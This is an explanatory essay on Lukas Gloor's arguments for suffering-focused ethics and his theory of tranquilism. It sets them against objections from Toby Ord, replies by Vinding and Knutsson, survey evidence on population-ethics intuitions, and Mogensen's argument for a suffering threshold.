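# Lukas Gloor's case for suffering-focused ethics and tranquilism

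## The Effective Altruism Foundation and the debate over suffering before 2016

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give the prevention of suffering primary or particular importance. Lukas Gloor, a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, made a case for it in two online essays. In *The case for suffering-focused ethics*, Gloor (2016) gave four separate reasons for putting suffering first, which he meant to appeal even to people who also value other things. In *Tranquilism*, Gloor (2017) proposed that a moment is bad for someone only to the extent that she craves a change in it, so quiet contentment is as good as ecstasy. The essays mattered most to the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), the charity behind the institute, because how it should assign its money and researchers depended in part on how much suffering weighs against happiness.

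Effective altruists use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) built up their movement in Switzerland, Germany and Austria between 2012 and 2018, and describes its aim as "doing the most good in terms of reducing suffering". One of its early projects, Raising for Effective Giving, was founded in 2014 and collected donations from poker professionals. Donors have given about $14 million through it, including more than $6 million to fight global poverty. In 2016 EAF launched a ballot initiative in Zurich for a larger and better-targeted aid budget, and 70% of voters accepted a counterproposal in 2019 that raised the budget from about $3 million to about $8 million a year. Sentience Politics, a think tank that EAF set up in 2013, campaigned against factory farming. Another project studied wild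 animals, which are so numerous that their suffering matters enormously if species makes no moral difference.

The Foundational Research Institute (FRI) opened in 2013 as EAF's research arm. Brian Tomasik, a former Microsoft engineer, was one of its co-founders. According to the EA Forum's *Brian Tomasik* entry, he did perhaps more than anyone to establish wild animal welfare as a field. The institute took its present name, the Center on Long-Term Risk, in 2020.

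None of the early projects needed a special theory of suffering, because someone who cares as much about happiness as about suffering can also want fewer hungry people and fewer caged hens. The theories differ on other questions, above all whether it is good to bring more happy beings into existence.

### Happiness minus suffering

Utilitarians judge an act by its effect on everyone's combined well-being, but they disagree about how to weigh happiness against suffering. The philosopher Magnus Vinding, a former classical utilitarian, writes in *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) that classical utilitarians consider happiness and suffering morally symmetric and hold that we should maximise happiness minus suffering. Negative utilitarians want to minimise suffering, and give happiness much less weight or none.

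A classical utilitarian scores a world with 10 units of happiness and 4 of suffering at 10 − 4 = +6. Someone who counts suffering triple scores it at 10 − (3 × 4) = −2, and someone who counts only suffering scores it at −4. An empty world scores 0 on all three methods, so the classical utilitarian ranks the inhabited world above it and the other two rank it below. If the inhabited world had more than 12 units of happiness, the person who counts suffering triple would also rank it above the empty one. The person who counts only suffering would not, because added happiness doesn't change their score, which can never exceed zero.

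A lexical threshold, by contrast, is a degree of suffering beyond which no amount of happiness can compensate. Someone who believes in such a threshold may still score the world in the example at +6 if its 4 units of suffering are scattered headaches. But if they are an hour of torture, she ranks the world below an empty one, even if the 10 units of happiness become 10 million.

The question of the empty world is part of population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Gloor came to his views through that subject. In the acknowledgments of *Tranquilism*, he recalls discussing its problems at length between 2011 and 2014 with Adriano Mannino, a Swiss philosopher active in the same movement, and says that they worked out some of the paper's ideas in those discussions. They found similar and more elaborate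 concepts in Buddhism only afterwards. Gloor had been vaguely aware of sayings such as "desire is suffering", but he credits certain views in the philosophy of mind with first leading him to think of suffering as craving. An earlier draft was titled "Buddhist axiology", a term that another writer, Bruno Contestabile, had coined independently. Because Gloor's theory of experience grew out of problems in population ethics, its origin is relevant when the theory's answers to those problems are convenient.

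### Toby Ord's objections

In February 2013, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, tried to talk his friends out of negative utilitarianism in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*. He wrote that he was surprised to find friends and acquaintances in the movement who held the view. Mainstream philosophers treated it as a non-starter, he said, and to his knowledge none had ever supported it. He traced the idea to Karl Popper, who wrote in 1945 that suffering makes a direct moral appeal for help, while there is no similar call to make a contented man happier. R. N. Smart named the view in 1958 and raised its most famous objection, that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world because the suffering involved would be small compared with that of everyday life.

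Ord had no quarrel with the utilitarian half of the theory. His target was the asymmetry between suffering and happiness, and he sorted its defenders by how strong an asymmetry they accept:

- Absolute negative utilitarians count only suffering.
- Lexical negative utilitarians count happiness too, but hold that no amount of it outweighs any suffering, however slight.
- Lexical threshold negative utilitarians hold that only some amounts of suffering are beyond outweighing.
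- Weak negative utilitarians accept an exchange rate, such as the tripling above, or some more complicated function.

Ord set apart two groups who are classical utilitarians in theory but lean toward negative utilitarianism in practice. One believes that suffering outweighs happiness in all or most human lives. The other believes only that relieving suffering is often more effective than promoting happiness, which he thought perfectly reasonable.

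He argued against the absolute view by imagining a joyful utopia, free of suffering, whose inhabitants are about to lose nearly all their happiness and be left with only the mild pleasures of muzak and potatoes, an image he borrowed from Derek Parfit. An absolute negative utilitarian who could prevent this would have no reason to do so. He thought the lexical view was little better, because it would require reducing everyone in the utopia to muzak and potatoes if that would spare one inhabitant a thumb prick from a rose thorn.

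The threshold view is harder to attack. Ord imagined a series of pains from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each pain is at most *k* times as bad as the one below it, for some finite *k*, then after *n* steps agony is at most *k*ⁿ times as bad as a pinprick, which is a finite number. The same reasoning applies to reducing the number of sufferers from a million to one. Suppose that a happy year can outweigh a single pinprick. Then enough happiness can outweigh a million people's agony, which contradicts the threshold view. To keep the view, a defender must accept one of three claims: that one of two nearly identical pains is infinitely worse than the other, that one extra pinprick can make things infinitely worse, or that there is a limit to how much value additional happiness can bring. Ord found all three unintuitive, though he could imagine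 someone accepting one if pressed. In his 2016 essay, Gloor treated something like the limit on happiness as plausible.

Ord's main argument applies to every version of negative utilitarianism. It starts from the problem that happiness and suffering have no obvious common unit. If units are scaled by moral importance, a unit of one matters as much as a unit of the other by definition, and weak negative utilitarianism becomes the same as classical utilitarianism. The only other candidate Ord saw was to scale them by how much each contributes to a person's own well-being. But suppose everyone wants to accept 5 such units of suffering to gain 10 of happiness, as people do on a small scale when they go to the gym or sprint for a bus to reach the theatre. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness, the moral sum is 10 − 15 = −5, so the weak negative utilitarian has to forbid a trade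 that is better for everyone involved. A negative utilitarian could avoid this result by denying that happiness contributes to well-being at all, which Ord dismissed as "a crazy view about what is good for someone". Four years later Gloor defended something close to that view, at least for the value of experiences.

Ord also described practical implications that he found hard to believe. If the average life is bad on balance, then, other things being equal, the death of one's mother is a great benefit, and the best health system saves as few lives as possible. He suggested that people drawn to negative utilitarianism may really want to help the worst off first, or may doubt that creating new lives has value, and that other theories fit those intuitions with fewer problems.

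### Vinding's reply

In an early reply, Simon Knutsson (2016), a philosopher who also wrote for FRI, objected that Ord made strong claims without caveats or pointers to published work that challenges them. In 2022, the Center for Reducing Suffering published Vinding's fuller reply, *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*.

Vinding's best point is that Ord overlooked felt intensity as a common scale for suffering and happiness. If we can compare the intensity of a pain with that of a pleasure, which Vinding grants is questionable, a weak negative utilitarian can say that suffering reduces a person's well-being more than equally intense happiness increases it. The extra weight is then part of the account of what is good for each person, so the theory no longer forbids bargains that benefit everyone. A weak negative utilitarian will still disagree with Ord about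 which bargains those are, but that is a disagreement about well-being, which Ord cannot settle by stipulating the units. Vinding also notes that classical utilitarians need to explain what it means for suffering to matter "as much" as happiness.

Ord is partly right about the threshold view. He speaks of one pain being "finitely" or "infinitely" many times as bad as another, which assumes that we can represent badness with real numbers and add them up. A defender of thresholds rejects this assumption, and can say that agony is worse than any number of pinpricks without calling it infinitely worse. But a sequence of progressively milder pains raises a problem even without numbers. If for every pain in the sequence some quantity of the next milder pain is worse, and "worse than" is transitive, then some quantity of pinpricks is worse than agony. The defender still has to say which premise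 fails. Vinding denies that the defender needs a sharp cut-off, and cites a 2021 paper in which Knutsson applies many-valued logic to such sequences.

Vinding also suspects that the utopia cases exploit status quo bias, our tendency to prefer whatever we already have. Ord describes a "threat", and people who are "reduced" to potatoes. Vinding suggests starting from nothing instead, and choosing between creating a blissful world and creating one whose inhabitants are wholly untroubled and miss nothing. He sees no clear mistake in picking the untroubled one. The criticism is pointed because Ord himself had published a test for status quo bias with Nick Bostrom in 2006. Vinding's version removes the sense of loss, but it will not persuade someone who would still rather create the blissful world, and the absolute view requires that there be no reason at all to prefer that world.

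Several of Vinding's other replies apply Ord's examples to classical utilitarianism. He argues that a classical utilitarian must also think some deaths would be good, other things being equal, and must approve of torturing someone's mother if that produced enough bliss elsewhere. These replies show that classical utilitarianism also has ugly implications, but not that negative utilitarianism has none. Vinding answers more directly on health care, arguing that a negative utilitarian would do better to copy Belgium or the Netherlands, with their access to pain relief and voluntary euthanasia, than a failed state.

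Ord's claim that no mainstream philosopher had supported negative utilitarianism is too strong. Vinding repeats a list compiled by Knutsson that includes Thomas Metzinger, Clark Wolf and J. W. N. Watkins. But several people on it hold views that are only close to negative utilitarianism. Watkins called himself only "a sort of negative utilitarian". Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist distinguished sixteen kinds of negative utilitarianism in 1995 and settled on one so weak that FRI's bibliographer, Daniel (2016), was unsure in *Bibliography of Suffering-Focused Views* whether to call it suffering-focused.

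### A wider family

Vinding's more general complaint is that Ord opens with the unpopularity of negative utilitarianism and then attacks the asymmetry, which many philosophers accept while rejecting utilitarianism. FRI wanted a word for what those people have in common. Daniel wrote in 2016 that "suffering-focused" was the institute's own term, not an established one, and that it covered views from population ethics, axiology and normative ethics. Vinding credits Tomasik with coining it and says its purpose was practical, to unite people who share the aim of reducing suffering but disagree about theory. In *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), Gloor stresses that most of the views he has in mind are pluralistic, meaning that their holders think other things matter morally too.

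In an introduction for the Effective Altruism Forum, Knutsson and Vinding describe a wide range of suffering-focused views. Some combine a duty to minimise suffering with rights that protect life and autonomy. Others give suffering priority in politics but leave people freer in private life. In a 1979 dissertation, Ragnar Ohlsson argued that we may never benefit people whose lives are already acceptable if someone else would die, suffer unbearably or be degraded as a result. Smart's world-destruction objection has little force against people who hold such views, because they do not believe that the right act is always the one that leaves the least suffering. One can even hold both that nothing is positively good and that destroying anything is wrong.

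The label "suffering-focused" is so broad that accepting it commits a person to rather little, and Knutsson and Vinding concede that no sharp line separates these views from others. Adding rights to such a view doesn't answer every objection either. Anyone who gives suffering extra weight when ranking outcomes still has to explain why a person who chooses to accept some suffering for more happiness might make things worse. Ord's question about units also applies to them as much as to a strict negative utilitarian.

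### The standing of the two essays

Both of Gloor's texts are online essays, and neither has appeared in a journal. The first went up on 26 August 2016, and the Center on Long-Term Risk last revised it in August 2019. Its authorship is slightly unclear because Vinding cites it as the work of Gloor and Mannino, and Gloor calls it "our article".

*Tranquilism* dates from July 2017. Gloor says at the start that it is a draft of a paper he plans to submit to a peer-reviewed philosophy journal, and that comments from Knutsson had convinced him it needed more work first. No journal version seems to have followed, and there is no public sign that he submitted one. The institute's website still lists the paper as an online publication, and in 2022 Vinding counted it among the "informally published sources" on the subject.

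## The 2016 essay: four arguments for giving suffering priority

In the 2016 essay, which the Center on Long-Term Risk now publishes as the first in a series of three, Gloor describes four intuitions and argues that each can give someone enough reason to make suffering a moral priority. He claims only that a good theory should focus on suffering and doesn't present a finished one. He expects some readers to share one intuition and reject another. A critic who refutes one argument still has to answer the other three, but the four can't simply be combined, because some rest on assumptions that others deny.

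### Making people happy, not making happy people

Gloor describes two planets, one empty and the other home to 1,000 beings living in misery. You could fly to the empty planet and create 1,000,000 happy beings, or fly to the inhabited one and give the 1,000 the means to live happily. He asks where you would go first, and where you would go if you had time for only one trip. He thinks many people would help the 1,000.

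If a happy life scores +1 and a miserable one −1, helping the 1,000 gains 2 points each, or 2,000 in total. Creating the happy beings gains 1,000,000, which is 500 times as much, so a classical utilitarian prefers it. Giving suffering some extra weight hardly changes this. If suffering counts triple, helping still gains only 4,000, and suffering would have to count 999 times as much as happiness for the two trips to come out equal. So people who would help the 1,000 because they think the outcome better probably see something different about creating people, and aren't just giving suffering more weight.

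Gloor then reverses the case, asking whether 1,000 happy beings should become miserable or whether 1,000,000 new miserable beings should be created to keep them happy. He expects nearly everyone to choose the misery of the 1,000, and a classical utilitarian agrees, so the two sides disagree only about creating happy lives. The claim at issue, which philosophers call the procreation asymmetry, is that we have strong reason not to create miserable lives but little or no reason to create happy ones.

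The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Christoph Fehige built a theory of value on a similar thought in 1998. According to his antifrustrationism, a frustrated preference is bad, but a satisfied one is no better than no preference at all. If a frustrated preference scores −1 and a satisfied one 0, creating someone with 100 satisfied preferences scores 0. If just one of the 100 goes unmet, the score is −1, so creating almost any real person makes the world worse unless she does enough good for others. Peter Singer once compared preferences to debits on a moral ledger, which are good to clear but not worth creating just to clear. He later came to count added happiness as good.

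Gloor draws on Epicurus to defend the asymmetry, arguing that suffering is a problem for the being who suffers, while non-existence is not a problem for anyone. He suspects that non-existence troubles us because we confuse it with dying, which usually involves suffering or thwarted plans.

Several philosophers reject the asymmetry. Jeff McMahan defended a symmetrical view in 2009. William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that any good argument against creating a life of suffering would also be a good argument for creating a flourishing one. He asked readers to picture happy children growing up to live rewarding lives, and to consider whether their existence makes the world at least a little better. Vinding replies that "any argument" is too strong, since someone can hold that suffering is bad for the sufferer while missing pleasure is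 bad only for a person who exists to be deprived of it. He adds that the example confuses whether it is good for existing children to go on living with whether it is good to create new ones. He is right about the example. His first reply shows that the asymmetry is coherent, but it will persuade only those who already doubt that a happy life is good for the person who lives it.

Comparing two happy lives raises a harder problem. Gloor cites Hilary Greaves, who warned in 2017 that treating happy lives as neutral can lead to paradoxes that are hard to escape. Suppose that adding a fairly happy child to the world is exactly as good as adding nobody, and that the same is true of adding a very happy child. Then adding the fairly happy child is exactly as good as adding the very happy one, which hardly anyone believes. Gloor mentions this "strange" result in a footnote and doesn't try to avoid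 it.

His argument also relies on a claim about what many people find intuitive, which psychologists have since tested. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) ran nine online experiments with 5,776 participants in the United States. David Althaus, the second author, worked at Gloor's institute. In one experiment, 157 people imagined a world of a million people with neutral lives and rated how adding one more person would change it, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 as the midpoint. On average, they rated adding an extremely happy person 5.06 and an extremely unhappy one 3.08. The difference between these ratings' distances from the midpoint, 1.06 and 0.92, was not statistically significant. A follow-up with 369 people found the same symmetry for both an empty world and one with 10 billion people.

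So when people judge outcomes, most don't seem to share Narveson's neutrality. But *Two planets* is a question about what to do, and Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may think it wrong to create an unhappy person and merely commendable to create a happy one. Answers also change with the question. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a pilot in which people wanted roughly 100 happy people for every unhappy one before they would push a button to create a new world. Stijn Bruers, who publicly reviewed the survey in the *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, had only weak confidence in the finding of symmetry because he expected people's views to depend on which other populations they could choose. Gloor may still be right that most people would fly to the inhabited planet, but they might go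 because they feel a duty to rescue those in need, while believing that a million happy lives would be good too.

### Torture-level suffering cannot be counterbalanced

In his second argument, Gloor asks readers to choose between dying painlessly now and enduring the worst possible torture for a week. The torture would be followed by forty years of bliss in an experience machine (a virtual reality that feels completely authentic) and then a painless death. Either way you leave your family and projects behind, so the choice depends only on how the experiences feel. Gloor thinks that choosing to die now suggests that, at least for some people, even much larger amounts of happiness cannot make up for torture.

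But forty years is about 2,000 weeks, so someone who refuses has turned down a ratio of 2,000 to 1. She might still accept a million years of bliss, in which case she gives suffering a very large but finite weight relative to bliss and has no lexical threshold.

Other people would accept the bargain as it stands. Gloor replies that their reasons may be personal, such as a taste for novelty or adventure, and may not apply to decisions about anyone else. He also points out that their view would change over time. During the torture they would want it to stop no matter what, and after a few years of bliss they might call it worthwhile. If the torture started again, they would probably change their minds again.

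The *Consciousness board* thought experiment is meant to separate trade-offs within a life from trade-offs between lives. You are sitting in the shade on a hot beach without sandals, and you decide that a swim is worth the pain of crossing the sand. Now suppose you control a supercomputer that can create conscious experiences. You could use 10% of its capacity for painful moments on hot sand and 90% for happy moments of swimming, with no memory or anticipation connecting them. Gloor finds it much less obvious that this is worth doing, and isn't sure what "worth it" would mean here, because whoever feels the pain gets nothing in return.

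A classical utilitarian can reply that compensation means the two sets of experiences together are better than nothing. The example is also too broad for an argument about torture, since walking on hot sand is only mildly painful. If separate moments cannot compensate one another, the problem affects every trade of pain for pleasure. It may even affect an ordinary walk across the sand to the sea, because the painful moment does not include the pleasure of the swim.

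The survey results are mostly unfavourable to Gloor. Caviola and colleagues asked 474 people how much happiness a world would need to be better than no world, if the happiness felt like falling in love and the unhappiness like torture. The average answer was about 76% for the share of happy people and 75% for the share of happy time in each person's life, so participants treated trade-offs between lives much like trade-offs within them. In another experiment, where the unhappy people suffered the worst pain imaginable and the happy people enjoyed the greatest bliss, the average answer was 72%. Anyone who thought no amount of bliss could compensate for such pain should have said 100%.

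People are more cautious when they have to cause the suffering. In a 2001 pilot by Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, which the same paper describes, all 14 participants refused to press a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and someone else ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. All 14 also refused when the pleasure would instead go to ten other people for one minute each. When asked how many people would have to feel a minute of pleasure before they would press the button, all but one said no number would be enough. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the pilot about creating a new world.

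That difference also matters for Gloor's literary example, Ursula K. Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) argues that readers side with those who leave Omelas because the city wrongs the child by using her. He then imagines that she lives in a distant country and that the city's happiness doesn't depend on her suffering, although rescuing her would destroy that happiness. In this version, he no longer feels that leaving her there for the sake of the city's happiness is unjustified.

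Mogensen, who also worked on the survey, nevertheless found a serious argument for a threshold. It has two main premises:

- Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- However many excellent lives we add to a world, we make it worse overall if we also add enough lives that are not worth living, even if those lives are only barely bad.

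He also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people who are the same in both outcomes make no difference to the ranking. The last assumption is called separability. The conclusion follows in three steps:

1. Suppose that one tortured life were at least as good as some number *k* of barely bad lives. Then two tortured lives would be at least as good as 2*k* barely bad ones, and ten billion would be at least as good as ten billion times *k*. This contradicts the first premise, so one tortured life must be worse than any number of barely bad lives.
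2. Take any number of excellent lives. By the second premise, some number *n* of barely bad lives outweighs them.
3. One tortured life is worse than those *n* barely bad lives, so it outweighs the excellent lives too, however many there are.

Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion. It seems to imply that it would be better if nobody were ever born again, because someone will almost certainly live a tortured life in the future. If we drop the first premise, we are most naturally led to the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, that enough barely bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of agony. If we drop the second, we have to say that some lives are so good that they justify any number of barely bad ones. Giving up the assumption that we can rank any two populations helps little, because a large enough group of tortured lives would still outweigh everything else. Even ten billion such lives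 would be a tiny fraction of the 10²⁸ future people in one estimate.

The argument supports only part of Gloor's position. It concerns people whose whole lives are terrible, so it doesn't settle whether forty years of bliss can make up for a week of torture in the same life. But it does show that those who reject a threshold between lives must accept something else that sounds bad.

Defenders can make the threshold less abrupt. Suppose that suffering of intensity *s* requires *s*/(10 − *s*) units of happiness to compensate for it. Intensity 5 then requires 1 unit, 9 requires 9, 9.9 requires 99 and 9.99 requires 999, and at 10 no amount is enough. The amount required rises without limit as intensity approaches 10, so there is no sudden jump from a modest amount to an infinite one. But comparisons between pains are still hard to accept. Someone who held this view would let a trillion people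 suffer for an hour at 9.99 to spare one person an hour at 10.

Mogensen also mentions Michael Huemer's objection that lexical theories become absurd when outcomes are uncertain. A drive to the beach carries a tiny chance of burning to death in a crash. If any chance of such suffering outranks every pleasure, nobody should drive for fun. If very small chances don't count, defenders of these theories have to explain why they still don't count over billions of drives, when it is almost certain that someone will burn.

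### Happiness as the absence of suffering

The third argument is that untroubled contentment lacks nothing, an idea Gloor developed into a theory of cravings a year later. In the 2016 essay, he supports it with a thought experiment in which 1,000 Buddhist monks are meditating in a temple in flawless contentment. The temple will collapse in ten minutes and kill them all. You cannot prevent this, but you can press a button that releases a drug into the air and gives them intense euphoria without side effects. The monks are already fully satisfied with what they have achieved, so the drug would change only how they feel.

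Gloor thinks pressing the button seems nice but not important, and doubts it should ever take precedence over relieving even mild suffering elsewhere. He then considers turning the mild suffering of 1,000 people into extreme agony, and argues that nobody could think this makes little difference. He concludes that extra happiness and extra suffering don't matter in the same way.

Critics may suspect status quo bias, since it might seem bad to send the monks back to meditation if they were already euphoric. Gloor concedes that more people would then see the lack of euphoria as a loss, but replies that the monks would still be perfectly fine. His reply supports his claim that meditation is a very good state, though it doesn't show that euphoria is no better, because a person can be perfectly fine and still have something to gain.

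His contrast with agony has another weakness, because the step from mild pain to agony may be much larger than the step from contentment to euphoria. Caviola and colleagues tried to remove this difference by telling 278 people that a population's mild happiness and mild suffering were equal in intensity. On average, participants still wanted about 62% of the population to be happy, or roughly 1.6 happy people for each unhappy one, but the most common answer was 51%. These results fit a modest extra weight for suffering and give little support to the idea that more pleasure has no value.

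### Other values have diminishing returns

The last argument is compatible with happiness being good in itself. Gloor suggests that people stop caring much about additional happiness once there is a lot of it, but never stop caring about additional suffering. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who compared his own morality to a painting with some dirt on it. Karnofsky would very much like the dirt removed, but suspects that making the painting larger would matter less and less to him.

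Gloor's test case is a version of the Repugnant Conclusion, which Derek Parfit described in 1984. Parfit argued that if we simply add up well-being, a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than ten billion people with excellent lives. In Gloor's version, ten billion people are maximally happy and never suffer. We could multiply their number by a billion, but then everyone would experience a lot of mild suffering, a fair amount of moderate suffering and some moments of strong suffering, though they would all still consider their lives worth living. Gloor expects most people to prefer the smaller civilisation. He also expects many of them to welcome doubling its population if everyone stayed perfectly happy. He infers that they value new happy lives, but value each additional one less as the population grows.

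But the larger civilisation has more people and also contains suffering where there was none before. Someone might reject it because of the suffering, or because the average life is worse, without thinking that happiness has diminishing returns.

Simple addition also leads to the Very Repugnant Conclusion, in which the larger population includes people whose lives are hellish. Ten billion lives at +100 have a total value of one trillion. If ten billion lives at −100 replace them, adding just over 200 trillion lives at +0.01 produces a higher total. If the value happiness can add is limited but the harm suffering can add is not, enough terrible lives will outweigh any number of slightly happy ones.

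The survey supports this argument more than the other three. Caviola and colleagues asked 789 people to choose between civilisations that differed only in size, on a scale where 7 was a strong preference for the larger. When everyone was happy, the average was 5.12 for 10,000 people against 1,000, but only 3.71 for ten billion against one billion, a slight preference for the smaller. When everyone was unhappy, the average fell from 3.04 to 2.32 as the numbers rose, showing a stronger preference for the smaller civilisation. Worries about crowding may explain part of the result, since some participants mentioned crowding even though the instructions had ruled it out.

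Another experiment contradicts Gloor's claim that most people would always count more suffering beings as worse. Participants tended to prefer 1,000 people at −100 plus another 1,000 at −90 over the first 1,000 alone, apparently because the additional sufferers raised the average. Yet when asked in general terms, the same participants said that adding such people is bad. Common intuitions about large numbers are too inconsistent for an argument to rely on them heavily.

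The idea is also hard to turn into a formula. Suppose that a population of *n* happy people, each of whom suffers very slightly, has the value

V(*n*) = 100*n*/(*n* + 10) − 0.01*n*.

The first term is the value of happiness, which can never reach 100. The second is the disvalue of suffering, which grows steadily with population. The total is about 50 for 10 people and 89 for 1,000, but it falls to zero at 9,990 people and to about −100 at 20,000. The formula is only an illustration, but any formula that limits the total value of happiness and not the total disvalue of slight suffering has the same problem. If the population is large enough, a few headaches in each happy life make the total negative.

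Gloor concedes the problem in a footnote. He suggests that minor suffering in otherwise happy lives never adds up to a negative total. He also suggests that a being that exists only for a few moments of suffering does make a world of happy people worse, and so probably do moments of torture in a usually happy life. This avoids the bad result, but a mild pain then counts differently depending on whose life it belongs to. In the *Consciousness board*, Gloor removed exactly this connection between moments of the same life.

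Diminishing returns raise another problem. If the value of a new happy life depends on how many happy people there are already, it may depend on people who lived long ago or far away. Mogensen quotes Parfit's objection to such views, that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children". Anyone who accepts this dependence has to give up separability, which Mogensen's argument for a threshold relies on.

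## The 2017 paper: tranquilism and the value of pleasure

In 2016, Gloor had only an intuition that his meditating monks lacked nothing. A year later, in *Tranquilism*, he turned it into a theory of what makes an experience good or bad for the person who has it. According to the theory, a moment is perfect if the person craves no change, and the stronger the craving, the worse the moment.

Hedonists place experiences on a scale that runs from pain through a neutral middle to pleasure, and they think a more pleasant moment is better, other things being equal. Gloor's scale has no positive half. It starts at perfect and runs downward. He compares eating pizza with eating potatoes, and some made-up numbers (they are an illustration and not his) bring out the difference:

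| Meal | Pleasure | Craving | Hedonist's score | Tranquilist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potatoes | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Pizza | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Pizza, eaten while wanting something else | 8 | 1 | 8 | −1 |

The hedonist ranks both pizzas above the potatoes if 8 is the pleasure left after subtracting any irritation. The tranquilist is indifferent between the two contented meals and ranks the distracted one last.

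Zero is the highest value on a tranquilist's scale, and meditative calm, absorption in a video game and ecstasy all score zero. Gloor quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who suspects that states people report as neutral often contain a little boredom or worry they no longer notice. If so, people who find pleasure better than a neutral state may be comparing it with something slightly bad. Thought experiments about neutral states should account for this, but a hedonist can agree and still rank ecstasy above true calm.

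Tranquilism covers single moments, and the paper gives no rule for adding up cravings over time or across people. Tranquilists can therefore still disagree about whether an hour of torture is worse than any amount of discomfort from ill-fitting shoes.

### Cravings and other desires

Gloor defines a craving as a consciously felt need to change something about one's current experience. It can start with the thought of a different experience, as when a smoker imagines the rush of a cigarette, or with something bothersome in the present one, such as a tight shoe. At the extreme, a person in agony wants the whole experience to stop, no matter what it takes.

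Gloor distinguishes cravings from preferences. A person has preferences even while she is asleep, and she may not know whether they are satisfied. A craving exists only while something feels lacking, so it is always unsatisfied, and she cannot doubt that it is. He also separates cravings from reflection-based desires, such as wanting a university degree, which come from a person's considered goals.

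In one of Gloor's examples, a worker craves a day at the beach, then falls into an enjoyable conversation with a colleague and forgets about it. She never gets to the beach, but nothing is wrong any more. Gloor concludes that it doesn't matter what she craved, only that she was craving. For him, satisfying a craving is worth no more than forgetting it, so he disagrees with philosophers who think that satisfying desires is what makes a life go well. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, also divides desires into kinds, separating what genuinely attracts a person from what she is merely disposed to pursue, but he does so to identify which desires benefit her when they are satisfied.

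Under tranquilism, pleasure is valuable in roughly the way a painkiller is. It fills a person's attention and displaces the itches and worries that would otherwise bother her. In support, Gloor argues that whenever people act on a felt need, they are motivated by suffering, even if they seem to be chasing pleasure, and that they will often settle for a distraction. Someone who craves alcohol may go out with friends instead, and someone with a headache may watch Netflix or go to bed early. Their willingness to accept a substitute is good evidence that they want relief, but weaker evidence that the evening with friends was valuable only for the relief it brought.

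Gloor ends his account of motivation with a case about pleasure. It is three in the morning and you are half-asleep in a warm bed, neither thirsty nor obliged to get up. You learn that you could have the most intense pleasure of your life if you walked through the cold for a minute. The pleasure would last two hours, and you would remember none of it. You might go because you have set yourself the goal of a pleasurable life, or because imagining the pleasure makes you crave it. Otherwise, Gloor thinks, it is perfectly fine to stay in bed.

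If the bed and the pleasure both score 0 and the cold walk scores below 0, his theory supports the stronger verdict that going is worse for you as far as experience is concerned. Your contentment at three in the morning also cannot show that what you would miss is unimportant. Suppose the walk would instead spare you two hours of agony later that night, which you would also forget. You might be just as comfortable and just as unwilling to move, but staying would be a mistake. To treat the two cases differently, a tranquilist has to appeal to the difference between future agony and future pleasure, and that is the point in dispute.

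People with pain asymbolia report that they feel pain but aren't bothered by it, and some Buddhist teachers describe a similar detachment that comes with practice. Gloor argues that if we see no moral reason to prevent such pain, the badness of ordinary pain must lie in the craving for it to end, not in the sensation. He adds that this depends on the conditions working as people describe them. But many hedonists would say that by "pain" they mean unpleasantness, which these patients don't feel. Pain asymbolia separates the sensation of pain from its badness, but it doesn't show that the badness is a craving. It also has no bearing on whether pleasure is good.

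### Epicurus and the value of being unconscious

Gloor takes from Buddhism and Epicurus the idea that tranquillity is among the best experiences. Epicurus's goal was *ataraxia*, an untroubled mind, and he wrote that we need pleasure only when its absence pains us. Gloor finds similar ideas in Hinduism. He suggests that tranquilism might seem natural to anyone raised in these traditions, which is a reasonable answer to someone who calls the theory absurd on its face.

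The traditions don't match Gloor's theory exactly. In the Buddha's Fire Sermon, even pleasant feelings burn with craving, whereas Gloor thinks intense pleasure can be free of it. Scholars also disagree about Epicurus. Voorhoeve (2021), in *The Pleasures of Tranquillity*, argues on Epicurean grounds that the best life is one in which a person reaches tranquillity and enjoys its pleasures until death. If tranquillity has pleasures, it is harder to see why someone should be indifferent between tranquillity and feeling nothing.

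Gloor's definition of tranquilism covers only conscious moments, but he extends it to dreamless sleep, death and never being born, on the ground that a state can be a problem only if someone experiences it as one. Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because it has not come while we exist, and we no longer exist once it comes. Modern critics such as Jeff McMahan and Shelly Kagan reply that death is bad because it deprives us of the good experiences we would otherwise have had. For a hedonist, losing thirty happy years is a large loss of positive value. Tranquilism makes the Epicurean position consistent because it holds that no experience has positive value, so death cannot deprive us of any.

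Applied consistently, tranquilism implies that nearly everyone would be better off dying painlessly now if only the value of experience counted, because almost any future contains some cravings. Gloor admits that his theory has counterintuitive implications about killing happy people to prevent small amounts of suffering. He answers that people have goals, including staying alive, and that these can matter morally in their own right.

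### The objections Gloor answers

One objection is that happiness motivates us just as directly as suffering does. If a craving is a wish for the present experience to change, happiness might include a wish for it to continue. Gloor replies that not all happiness fits this description. People who feel content after taking a sleeping pill rarely fight sleep to prolong the feeling. He is right about sleeping pills, but the critic needs only some happiness to include this wish, and Gloor concedes that the pleasures of food and sex may well do so. He also replies that psychology can't settle whether creating a satisfied craving is better than preventing one. That is true, but it also limits what his own account of motivation can prove.

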